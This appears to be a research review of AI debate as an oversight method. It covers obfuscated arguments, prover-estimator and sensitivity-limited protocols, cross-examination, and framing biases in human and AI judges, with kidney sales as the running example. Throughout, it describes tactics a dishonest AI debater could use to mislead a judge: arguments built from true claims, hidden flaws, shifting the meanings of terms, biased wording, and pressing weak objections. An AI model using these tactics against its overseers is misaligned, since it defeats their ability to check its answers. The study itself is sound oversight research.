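### True claims, wrong answer

Barnes and colleagues saw this in their physics debates. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. With the floating ice cube that contains an air bubble, for example, a debater could argue:

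1. The bubble makes the ice cube bigger.
2. When the ice melts, the air escapes, so what remains takes up less space.
3. Therefore the water level falls.

The first two claims are true. But a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the level stays the same. An opponent who attacks either of the first two claims will lose, because the mistake is treating size as what matters.

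Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater had made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed. When both sides wrote at the same time, the honest debater could offer a better approach, but each round still pursued only one claim. If all the opponent's claims were true, pursuing any of them wasted a round.

The OpenAI team's solution was a rule it called meta-debate. Every argument comes with an extra question about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The debate can narrow to this question just as it can narrow to a sub-claim. The honest debater can therefore accept both true claims about the ice and spend the next round explaining why weight matters and size doesn't.

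The kidney question is harder to repair this way. The two advocates might break it up as follows:

| Consent, safety and supply | Exploitation, inequality and alternatives |
|---|---|
| Most adults can understand the operation and agree to it. | Most sellers would be people who badly need money. |
| Surgeons consider the operation safe enough for unpaid donors. | Kidneys would mostly pass from poorer people to richer ones. |
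| Payment would increase the number of kidneys available. | Governments could do more to encourage unpaid donation. |

A judge could accept all six statements. The first list supports legal sales and the second opposes them, although no statement in one contradicts a statement in the other. If the debate follows the first list, it may end with a ruling on surgical risk, and the judge will never rule on poverty.

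Meta-debate lets an advocate object that a list leaves out something important. But the judge must then decide which answer is better in light of all six statements, which is the original question with some of the facts settled. Physics determines whether size or weight matters to the water level, but nothing comparable determines how much sellers' poverty matters compared with deaths on the waiting list. The advocates also have to break up this new question, so they again choose how to do it.

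When a judge is asked which answer is "better", a skilled debater might also win by offering something the judge likes more than an answer. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* describes a tension between a judge's approval of solving a narrow task and their approval of many other things.

### Opposite verdicts from the same opinions

The choice of questions can decide a case even when it changes nobody's mind. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behavior breached it. The judges hold these views:

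| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, but wins by two to one if they vote directly on liability. Each judge is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

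Voting on each premise separately can even produce a result that every voter opposes. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do it if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the premises commits the group to the sacrifice. A panel that votes separately on consent, safety and supply could likewise legalize kidney sales against the wishes of every member.

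List and Pettit prove that this problem affects any procedure that shares certain features with majority voting. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority. It can overrule the majority on the conclusion or reject one of the premises instead.

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, considers somebody who exploits the problem on purpose. The chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree. The chair therefore removes that question from the agenda and replaces it with two others:

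| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? (added) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The two new votes together imply that prices will rise. An advocate who knows a panel's views could choose sub-claims in the same way.

Dietrich asks which voting rules would prevent this and distinguishes three levels of protection. Basic protection means a group's answer to a question on the agenda never depends on which other questions are on it. Full protection also covers the conclusions that the group's answers imply. Focal protection covers only conclusions that every member accepts.

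For any agenda with more than one issue, the only rules that give full protection are those that always follow the same member and those that give the same result whatever the members think. Focal protection is easier, because a panel can get it by adopting one member's complete set of answers. The panel can follow a different member in different cases, perhaps whoever is closest to the middle. With the three workers, this rule would reject the pay sacrifice whichever worker it followed.

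### What carries over to a single judge

Most debate protocols have one judge, so there are no votes to combine. Dietrich's model also assumes that each person's judgments stay the same whatever the agenda. A single judge who met this condition and was consistent would reach the same conclusion from any valid set of sub-claims. Dietrich notes that people whose judgments shift with the agenda would create further opportunities for manipulation, which the model leaves out. The judgments of someone who knows little about kidney sales are likely to shift, because the list of sub-claims may determine which considerations the judge thinks about.

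Uncertainty causes a problem even if the judge's views are fixed. List and Pettit treat a judgment as a yes or no, not as a degree of confidence. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in each of three independent sub-claims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. The judge would say yes to each one, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Under the fourth kidney rule, an advocate could win the whole debate on one of those sub-claims, even though the judge thinks the main claim is probably false.

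An AI judge may also behave like a panel. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used in training voted eight times on each exchange, and its votes could differ. It voted only on the final answer. If it had voted separately on each premise, the majorities could have conflicted, as they did in List and Pettit's court.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The honest debater in the ice example knows what is wrong with the other side's case. An obfuscated argument is harder to answer, because both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can efficiently locate the flaw. The OpenAI team found a way to construct such arguments in formal logic.

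Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, which both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. If A is true, it is the other way around. One of the claims must be false, but the debaters can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

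When the opponent challenges one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits it again. To defend the first claim, the debater picks another fifty-fifty statement, B, and to defend the second, a similar statement, C. There are now four claims:

| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A. | A is false and B is true. |
| If "if B, then A" is true, then A. | A is false and B is false. |
| If C, then "if A, then F" is true. | A is true and C is true. |
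| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'" is true, then "if A, then F" is true. | A is true and C is false. |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Each split doubles the number of claims, so after k splits there are 2ᵏ claims, each with a 1/2ᵏ chance of being false. Ten splits produce 1,024 claims, so an opponent who has to guess which side to follow each time has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the flaw, and the judge sees a long series of successful defenses.

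In the prime-counting game, Bob could follow the error because he knew the correct count for each half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a different question about primes where he can't. Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains an actual factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't find its factors. Bob knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to solve a problem so hard that encryption relies on it. The proof by Irving and colleagues that debate can decide any question in PSPACE avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

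Bob could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too. An expert might sense that the dishonest argument is oddly complicated, but that sense comes from solving many similar problems, so it is hard to justify to a judge.

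In the kidney debate, an advocate could base a forecast of supply on an economic model with hundreds of assumptions. The opponent might have good reasons to distrust the forecast, such as the failure of similar models elsewhere, but be unable to say which assumption is wrong.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, taking into account how they depend on each other. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks up that sub-claim. A person judges the last sub-claim. Alice chooses both how claims are broken up and which sub-claims to pursue, but Bob no longer has to find her mistake.

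Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob had to choose one to attack, he would have a 10% chance of picking the false one. Instead he can now say that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because he is sure that exactly one of the ten is false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be only 10 percentage points too low. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error will be at most about one point.

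The size of these errors matters because it determines Alice's reward. On average, she earns the following in each round:

stake × direction × (new estimate − old estimate)

The old estimate is the probability Bob gave the current claim in the previous round. The new estimate is the probability implied by his figures for the claim's sub-claims. The direction is 1 if Alice said the old estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces the new estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

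If Alice is honest and Bob gives her true claim a probability of only 20%, she says this is too low. If the probabilities he gives her sub-claims then imply 90%, she gains 0.7 times the stake. He can avoid this by also giving the true sub-claims low probabilities, but then she pursues one of them until he contradicts himself or the person at the end corrects him. The stakes rise every round, so her final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

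This works only if Alice's argument isn't too fragile. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true. Bob can give the same kind of answer that protected him when Alice was lying, saying that the claim is false but each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim, so honest Alice earns very little.

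Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the changes are related. When ρ is small, small doubts about individual sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper led to an error in its main theorem, which the team corrected in July 2026.

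With this condition, they prove two things about a debate with d levels of sub-claims:

- **Honest prover.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her breakdown is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Dishonest prover.** Whatever Alice's strategy, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This holds even if her arguments are unstable.

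A true claim can therefore lose if nobody can find a stable argument for it, but an unstable argument doesn't give a false claim an advantage. The rewards are small, so training may need many debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty. For example, if ρ is 4 and there are three levels, Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/256.

The second guarantee is only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and he may not find it. The proof constructs this strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This term is 4,096 for four sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. Bob must also know roughly as much as Alice, since a stronger prover could hide things from him.

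It is also unclear how many questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Barnes praised the theory in a comment on their post but did not think it solved the examples OpenAI had originally found. She pointed out that it excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge who always finds negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could word them to force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said it can defeat the approach before the debate begins.

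### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a later protocol that addresses fragility more directly. Alice breaks up her claim and states an answer to each sub-claim. If Bob then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

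The paper's example is a research claim that everyone agrees to accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | False answers needed if there is really no majority | Chance that Bob picks a false one at random |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 17 in 66, or about 26% |
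| 50 | At least 1 | At least 1 in 50, or 2% |

If Alice falsely claims a two-thirds majority, Bob has at least about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one paper, even if he doesn't know which ones are bad. If she claims a majority of one, he might have to check all 50. The protocol makes her lose in the second case without anyone checking a paper, because an argument that depends on fallible human judgments shouldn't fail when one of them is wrong.

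To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, he can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50, each paper needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If the limit is 4, the first argument passes and the second fails. Bob then picks a sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

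The paper proves that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ whatever strategy she uses, where ρ is the limit and d is the number of rounds. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and stay within the limit. People can therefore repeat the debate and reject her answer the first time she loses. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate may be as low as 1 in 64, and it could take about 190 debates to raise that chance to 95%.

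These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, though the protocol covers the same class of problems. They apply to every question instead of an average over many, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgment only through questions, because the number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to ρᵈ.

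This protocol would help little under the kidney rules, because its advantage comes from having more evidence than the conclusion needs. The rules require two to four sub-claims that together settle the main claim, which normally means that all of them must be true. One error then reverses the conclusion, so the sensitivity equals the number of sub-claims. Four sub-claims would pass a limit of 4, but three rounds of four produce 64 possible final claims, so picking a path by weight is no better than picking one of the 64 at random.

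### Agreeing on how the answers add up

Both protocols assume that everyone accepts the rule for turning answers about sub-claims into an answer to the main question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the parties fix this rule at the start, and people must be able to easily verify that a proposed breakdown fits it. The theory also treats a person's answer to the last sub-claim as the truth, so a moral judgment at the end is assumed to be correct.

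The six statements about kidney sales show that a moral dispute can lack an agreed way to weigh true statements. If all six are true and each counts as one vote, the result is a tie. An advocate could break it by adding a seventh true statement, perhaps one that restates an earlier point. Someone who thinks exploitation is enough to justify a ban would reject counting and say that a single statement decides the matter. The limit on sensitivity would work against this argument because it depends on one premise, but that is no reason to think it is wrong.

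In List and Pettit's court, the law already required a valid contract and a breach for liability. The designers of a kidney debate could similarly ask a legislature or an ethics committee to set the sub-claims and the rule for combining them, and could then assign the advocates to sides at random. The advocates could no longer choose the breakdown that suited them. However, the legislature or committee would have to decide whether exploitation can outweigh everything else, which is a large part of what the debate was supposed to settle.

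### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game, using multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and more capable AI models judged the final sub-claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' answers, and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

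Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was usually negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost all of them a probability near 50%.

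Guan and Hou say these results do not refute the theory. Its guarantees apply to a prover that can produce stable, relevant sub-claims and an estimator that responds well to them, and these models could do neither. The debates were also short, and none tested obfuscated arguments. The failure still matters for the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which depends on training that brings debaters close to equilibrium.

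The cause is less certain. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural rather than a result of using small models, but they also list model size among the likely reasons. Kenton and colleagues got useful results from debate training with a much more capable model, though their critic attacked whole solutions and never had to estimate probabilities for sub-claims. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure the final judge answers consistently, then training the estimator separately on well-formed sub-claims. They would test both models on long arguments with hidden flaws only after the two can learn together.

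## How sub-claims are worded and what their terms mean

Once the advocates know which sub-claims to debate, someone still has to word them, and an advocate can use the wording to gain an advantage in two ways. The advocate can use a term with several meanings and switch between them during the debate. The advocate can also use framing, which keeps the meaning the same but picks the accurate description most likely to persuade the judge. An opponent can expose a switch in meaning because it is a mistake in the argument, but a framed claim may contain no mistake to expose.

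### Terms that change their meaning

Barnes and colleagues describe the first tactic with a simple pattern:

1. X.
2. X implies Y.
3. So Y.

An advocate argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. In one sense it is true but doesn't imply Y, and in the other it would imply Y but is false. The advocate claims to have meant the true version if the opponent disputes X, and the version that would imply Y if the opponent disputes the implication.

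In a sample debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). One of the debater's sub-claims is that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, that count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in the range is 7 and the count is wrong.

The same thing happened in OpenAI's physics debates. One debater argued that when the air bubble escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the amount of water that a floating object pushes aside. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms, so that it pushes aside 900 liters of water with or without the air:

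| | Ice below the waterline | Air below the waterline | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 800 liters | 100 liters | 900 liters |
| After the air escapes | 900 liters | 0 liters | 900 liters |

Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over". X is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, which now pushes aside 100 liters more. But Y follows from X only if "the iceberg" means the ice and air together, and their total displacement hasn't changed.

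The opponent could explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. They have to be very short, and they require the judge to compare what the debater said in different rounds. The judge also can't rule against debaters just for being ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

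Cross-examination lets the opponent find out what a term means before choosing which step to attack. The opponent might ask a saved copy of the debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says the term covers only the ice, the opponent accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the step from that increase to the spill. If the copy includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the debater later contradicts the copy, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

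The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time. A debater may put the same question to about ten copies of the opponent and show the judge only the most useful answer. If each copy has a 20% chance of choosing the less common meaning, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, which makes it hard to stay vague. But the rule also applies to honest debaters, and one whose copies answer carelessly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving the opponent at least one careless answer to quote.

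Barnes and colleagues also claim that, in theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be much larger. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check.

For example, suppose a short program describes a map with 2²⁰⁰ countries, and Alice claims that three colors are enough to keep neighbors from matching. Nobody could write down her coloring. In an ordinary debate, she could make up each country's color when Bob asked about it and avoid any clash with her recent answers. With cross-examination, Bob can ask one copy of Alice about a country and another copy about its neighbor. If no coloring works, her answers must clash somewhere, and the judge only has to look at two colors. Bob still has to know which two countries to ask about, and the proof assumes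 that he has unlimited computing power. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure, in which one debater does a calculation and the other challenges a single step.)

OpenAI's two substitutes for debates between people also have weaknesses. If the debate rewinds after every surprising answer, a losing debater could keep restarting it to avoid finishing.

The other substitute uses teams of two. If Alice suspects Bob of changing his meaning, his partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which one Bob's partner wrote. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. A commenter on the post pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should always challenge, even if a wrong guess loses. Another suggestion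 was to have Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner disagree. But she could ask a question so obscure that two honest people would answer it differently.

Barnes and colleagues also have doubts about AI debaters. A copy might avoid the question, perhaps by calling it badly worded. They hope this would backfire, because a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. But they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency could still defeat the rule.

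They also expect problems in training. A debater does best if its own copies can predict its answers and its opponent can't, but the opponent may be a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a strategy.

### "Exploitation" under questioning

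An advocate in the kidney debate can use the same pattern by arguing that the law should forbid kidney sales because they exploit poor people. "Exploit" might mean that the buyer benefits from the seller's need for money, which is true of many kidney sales but also of many dangerous but legal jobs. Or it might mean that the buyer treats the seller unfairly. That is a better reason for a ban, but the advocate then has to show that the unfair treatment happens.

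Cross-examination can make the advocate choose one meaning, which shows the judge what the dispute is about. Once the meaning is clear in the iceberg example, only questions of fact remain. In the kidney example, the judge still has to decide whether a $5,000 payment is unfair, and the cross-examiner may also need to ask what "unfair" means.

An honest advocate may not have a settled definition of exploitation, so two copies of it might disagree about a seller who was desperate for money but happy with the deal. The rule would then penalize real uncertainty as though it were a trick.

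### Equivalent descriptions and human judgment

The best-known evidence on framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described by deaths, so 400 people would die under the first program. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the 152 people who read about lives saved, but only 22% of the 155 who read about deaths. Assuming the groups were alike, at least half would have chosen differently under the other description.

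Moral judgments are usually steadier than that. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed experiments and estimated that, on average, about 80% of moral judgments would stay the same when the wording or order changed. She was answering philosophers who argued that framing makes moral intuitions untrustworthy. The figure is reassuring for that purpose but less so for debate, because an advocate who can change one verdict in five will win many close cases.

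Expert judges may be just as susceptible to the effects of wording and order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested professional philosophers on a version of the disease problem and on cases about sacrificing one person to save several. The wording and order of the cases influenced the philosophers at least as much as they influenced other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these questions. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects.

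The evidence from full debates is weaker. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in jargon, verdicts moved 7.2 percentage points toward that side, but so few people judged those debates that the shift could be due to chance.

Wording might help false claims more than true ones. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 human judgments of factual claims, some reworded to sound, for example, emotional or authoritative. Wording affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no clear effect on true ones (p = 0.23). This would favor honest debaters if it held up, but the first result is only just significant, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

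### How wording affects AI judges

AI judges can be sensitive to changes in wording that don't affect people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared AI models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In its second experiment, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, while people didn't. A judge with this bias might say no to both "Should people be allowed to sell a kidney?" and "Should the law stop people from selling a kidney?", so the advocate who words the question would decide the verdict.

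*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 AI judges opposite questions about the same text, such as whether it was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. Across four tasks, contradiction rates ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for a very small Llama model. Random guessing would give 50%. Llama models tended to agree with whatever the question suggested, while OpenAI's models tended to disagree.

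A yes-or-no answer can reflect several biases at once. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by asking ten recent models whether they approved or opposed an action in 20 moral dilemmas, varying the questions' wording, order and answer labels. The models gave more than a million answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91, where 1 is the strongest possible. This combined a preference for the word "no" (0.70) with a preference for the option printed last (0.21).

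OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same test, at 0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favored whichever answer affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. A judge can therefore have a strong bias even if it seems consistent when a designer compares two opposite questions.

Wording had most influence when a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with three numbers: the model's opinion, θ, from −1 to 1; the pull of the wording, m; and s, which is larger when the model moves more gradually from one verdict to the other. The chance that it supports an action is

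1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

with a plus sign for the wording that helps and a minus sign for the one that hurts. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. A model with no opinion (θ = 0) supports the action 66% of the time under one wording and 34% under the other. If it strongly favors the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 97% and 88%. An advocate therefore gains most from wording on closely balanced questions, which are also the ones people are most likely to debate.

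*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found a similar pattern with longer descriptions. Retelling a conflict in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the conventions of the original website changed 21.3%. Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed the other person. Retelling a conflict is closer to what an advocate does than asking a question and its opposite. Hwang and colleagues didn't test euphemisms, so their results don't show how an AI judge would respond to "be compensated for" in place of "sell".

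### Selling, being compensated and giving up

Three versions of the main claim in the kidney debate could all pass the rule on neutral wording:

- Adults may sell a kidney.
- Adults may be compensated for a kidney.
- Adults may give up a kidney for money.

"Sell", "be compensated for" and "give up" can all describe the same $5,000 payment. "Sell" invites comparison with other things people sell, "be compensated for" suggests that the payment makes up for a loss, and "give up" draws attention to the loss. Which side benefits depends on the judge. A judge who thinks people should be free to trade may like "sell", while one who dislikes markets in medicine may not.

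"Compensated" can also change its meaning. Many countries let unpaid donors recover costs such as travel and lost wages. An advocate could say that compensation is already widely accepted, and that if it is acceptable, a $5,000 payment is too. The opponent can ask an earlier copy whether $5,000 counts as compensation for someone whose costs were $700. If the copy says yes, compensation in that sense is not widely accepted. If it says no, the accepted kind doesn't justify the payment.

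If the copy always answers that "compensation" means any payment for the kidney, including a profit, the term is clear and the argument no longer depends on a switch in meaning. The judge may still find the claim more attractive than one worded in terms of selling. Cross-examination can't correct this directly, because the advocate's answer is consistent and accurate.

An opponent's questions can bring out what a word only suggests. The opponent might ask whether a person who gives up a kidney for money is worse off overall. The advocate then has to either say yes and defend that claim or say no and reject the suggestion. The opponent can also get the advocate to agree that "be compensated for" and "sell" describe the same transaction, then use "sell" for the rest of the debate. In the disease problem, asking how many people would die under the first program would bring out the missing figure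 of 400 deaths. The judge would then have both descriptions but might still give more weight to the one they heard first.

Some framing effects may come partly from ambiguity. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (Mandel, 2014) found that most people took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the framing effect vanished when the description gave exact numbers. However, *"Exactly": The Most Famous Framing Effect Is Robust To Precise Wording* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) found that the effect persisted with similarly exact wording. Clarifying terms might therefore remove some framing effects, but designers can't rely on it.

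### Letting the opponent restate the claim

One remedy is to let the opponent restate each sub-claim before the debate continues. This would help with a problem Charlie Steiner raised about prover-estimator debate, which is that Alice, the advocate, words her claims to suit the judge's bias. But if the opponent's wording replaces the original, the opponent gains the advantage that the advocate loses. For example, if choosing the wording is worth six percentage points, the advocate goes from six points ahead to six points behind.

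The opponent could also change the claim itself. "Adults may be compensated for a kidney" might become "clinics may pay poor people to give up a kidney", which covers only some of the sales.

It would be safer to let the advocate refuse. If the advocate accepts the new wording and still wins, the win didn't depend on a favorable description. If the advocate refuses, they have to explain what the new wording adds or leaves out, and the debate can continue on that point. In the example, the advocate could object that the restatement leaves out sellers who aren't poor. The judge then decides whether the objection is fair. Explaining a refusal uses up the advocate's space, so an opponent could restate every claim just to exhaust it. Limiting the number of restatements would reduce that problem, but the opponent would still choose where to use them.

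### Showing the judge both wordings

Another remedy is to show the judge each side's wording of the same claim. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work, since reflecting on other descriptions didn't reduce framing effects. But their participants thought up the other descriptions themselves, while a judge would read one written by an opponent with good reason to make it convincing.

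With AI judges, a designer can give each wording to a separate copy of the judge and combine the verdicts. Huang found that combining a model's answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions gave a good estimate of its opinion. The estimate typically had a correlation of 0.87 with what the model decided when it could answer in its own words.

That works because the two questions are opposites, so a preference for "yes" helps one side in the first and the other side in the second. "Be compensated for" and "give up" aren't opposites, and the fair verdict need not lie halfway between them. Averaging also gives each advocate a reason to exaggerate, because if one side offers a moderate description and the other an extreme one, the result moves toward the extreme.

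The designer also has to decide what happens when the copies disagree. If the default is to leave the law unchanged, kidney sales stay illegal in most countries, so the advocate against sales gains from any wording that makes the copies disagree, even if it persuades only one of them.

Making the judge more consistent would reduce such disagreements. *DeFrame* (2026), a study of social bias in AI models, found that existing methods for reducing bias often left gaps between framings, and that pushing models to answer consistently narrowed these gaps. But a judge could become consistent by always following one side's wording.

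A neutral third version could serve as a standard for the other two. *JANUS* (2026) measures how AI systems present facts on behalf of an institution in this way. A second model compares each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact and decides whether the wording favors the institution's goal (by softening bad news, for example), harms it or does neither. In the kidney debate, the person who writes the neutral statement would have to choose between "sell", "be compensated for" and "give up", or find a fourth term that both sides accept, and so would have more influence over the wording than either advocate.

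## Which objection gets pressed

After both sides accept the wording of every sub-claim, someone still has to choose which one to dispute. The last disputed point decides the whole kidney debate, so an advocate who wants to win will press the objection most likely to succeed, even if another matters more.

Suppose the advocate for sales has argued that sellers can consent, that the operation is safe and that payment would make more kidneys available. The judge in this invented case tends to treat any doubt about a medical figure as proof of danger. The opponent has three objections to choose from:

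| Objection | Chance of winning with a well-informed judge | Chance of winning with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| People in debt can't freely agree to sell. | 50% | 45% |
| Payment would discourage unpaid donation. | 40% | 40% |
| The safety figures come from unpaid donors, who are healthier than most sellers would be. | 20% | 70% |

The opponent presses the objection about safety figures. It may be accurate, but it shows only that the risk is somewhat higher than the advocate claimed, and the debate never gets to debt or donation. With a well-informed judge, the opponent would have pressed the objection about debt and won half the time. Because the opponent can choose which objection to press, one weakness in the judge raises the opponent's win rate by 20 percentage points.

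### When a weak objection is worth raising

The rules Barnes and colleagues wrote at OpenAI offer some protection. When the advocate concedes an objection, it becomes part of the advocate's own argument instead of the subject of the next round. The advocate for sales could therefore accept that unpaid donors are healthier and still argue that the operation is safe enough.

However, a concession may make the judge think less of the case. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. A debater in a worse position can therefore gain from weaker objections. The honest debater should contest such an objection only if doing so gives a better chance of winning than conceding. Suppose the honest debater starts at 90% and would win a dispute about the objection 85% of the time. If conceding would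 lower the chance to 80%, the honest debater should contest the objection and accept an 85% chance. If conceding would lower it only to 88%, the honest debater should concede. In both cases, the weak objection has helped the dishonest debater.

This also makes concessions hard to interpret. Under the OpenAI rules, if the debaters conceded every objection, the judge was supposed to assume that those objections were probably valid and that there were no other obvious ones. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this instruction was wrong. What a judge can infer from a concession depends on why the debaters conceded, which depends on how they expected the judge to react.

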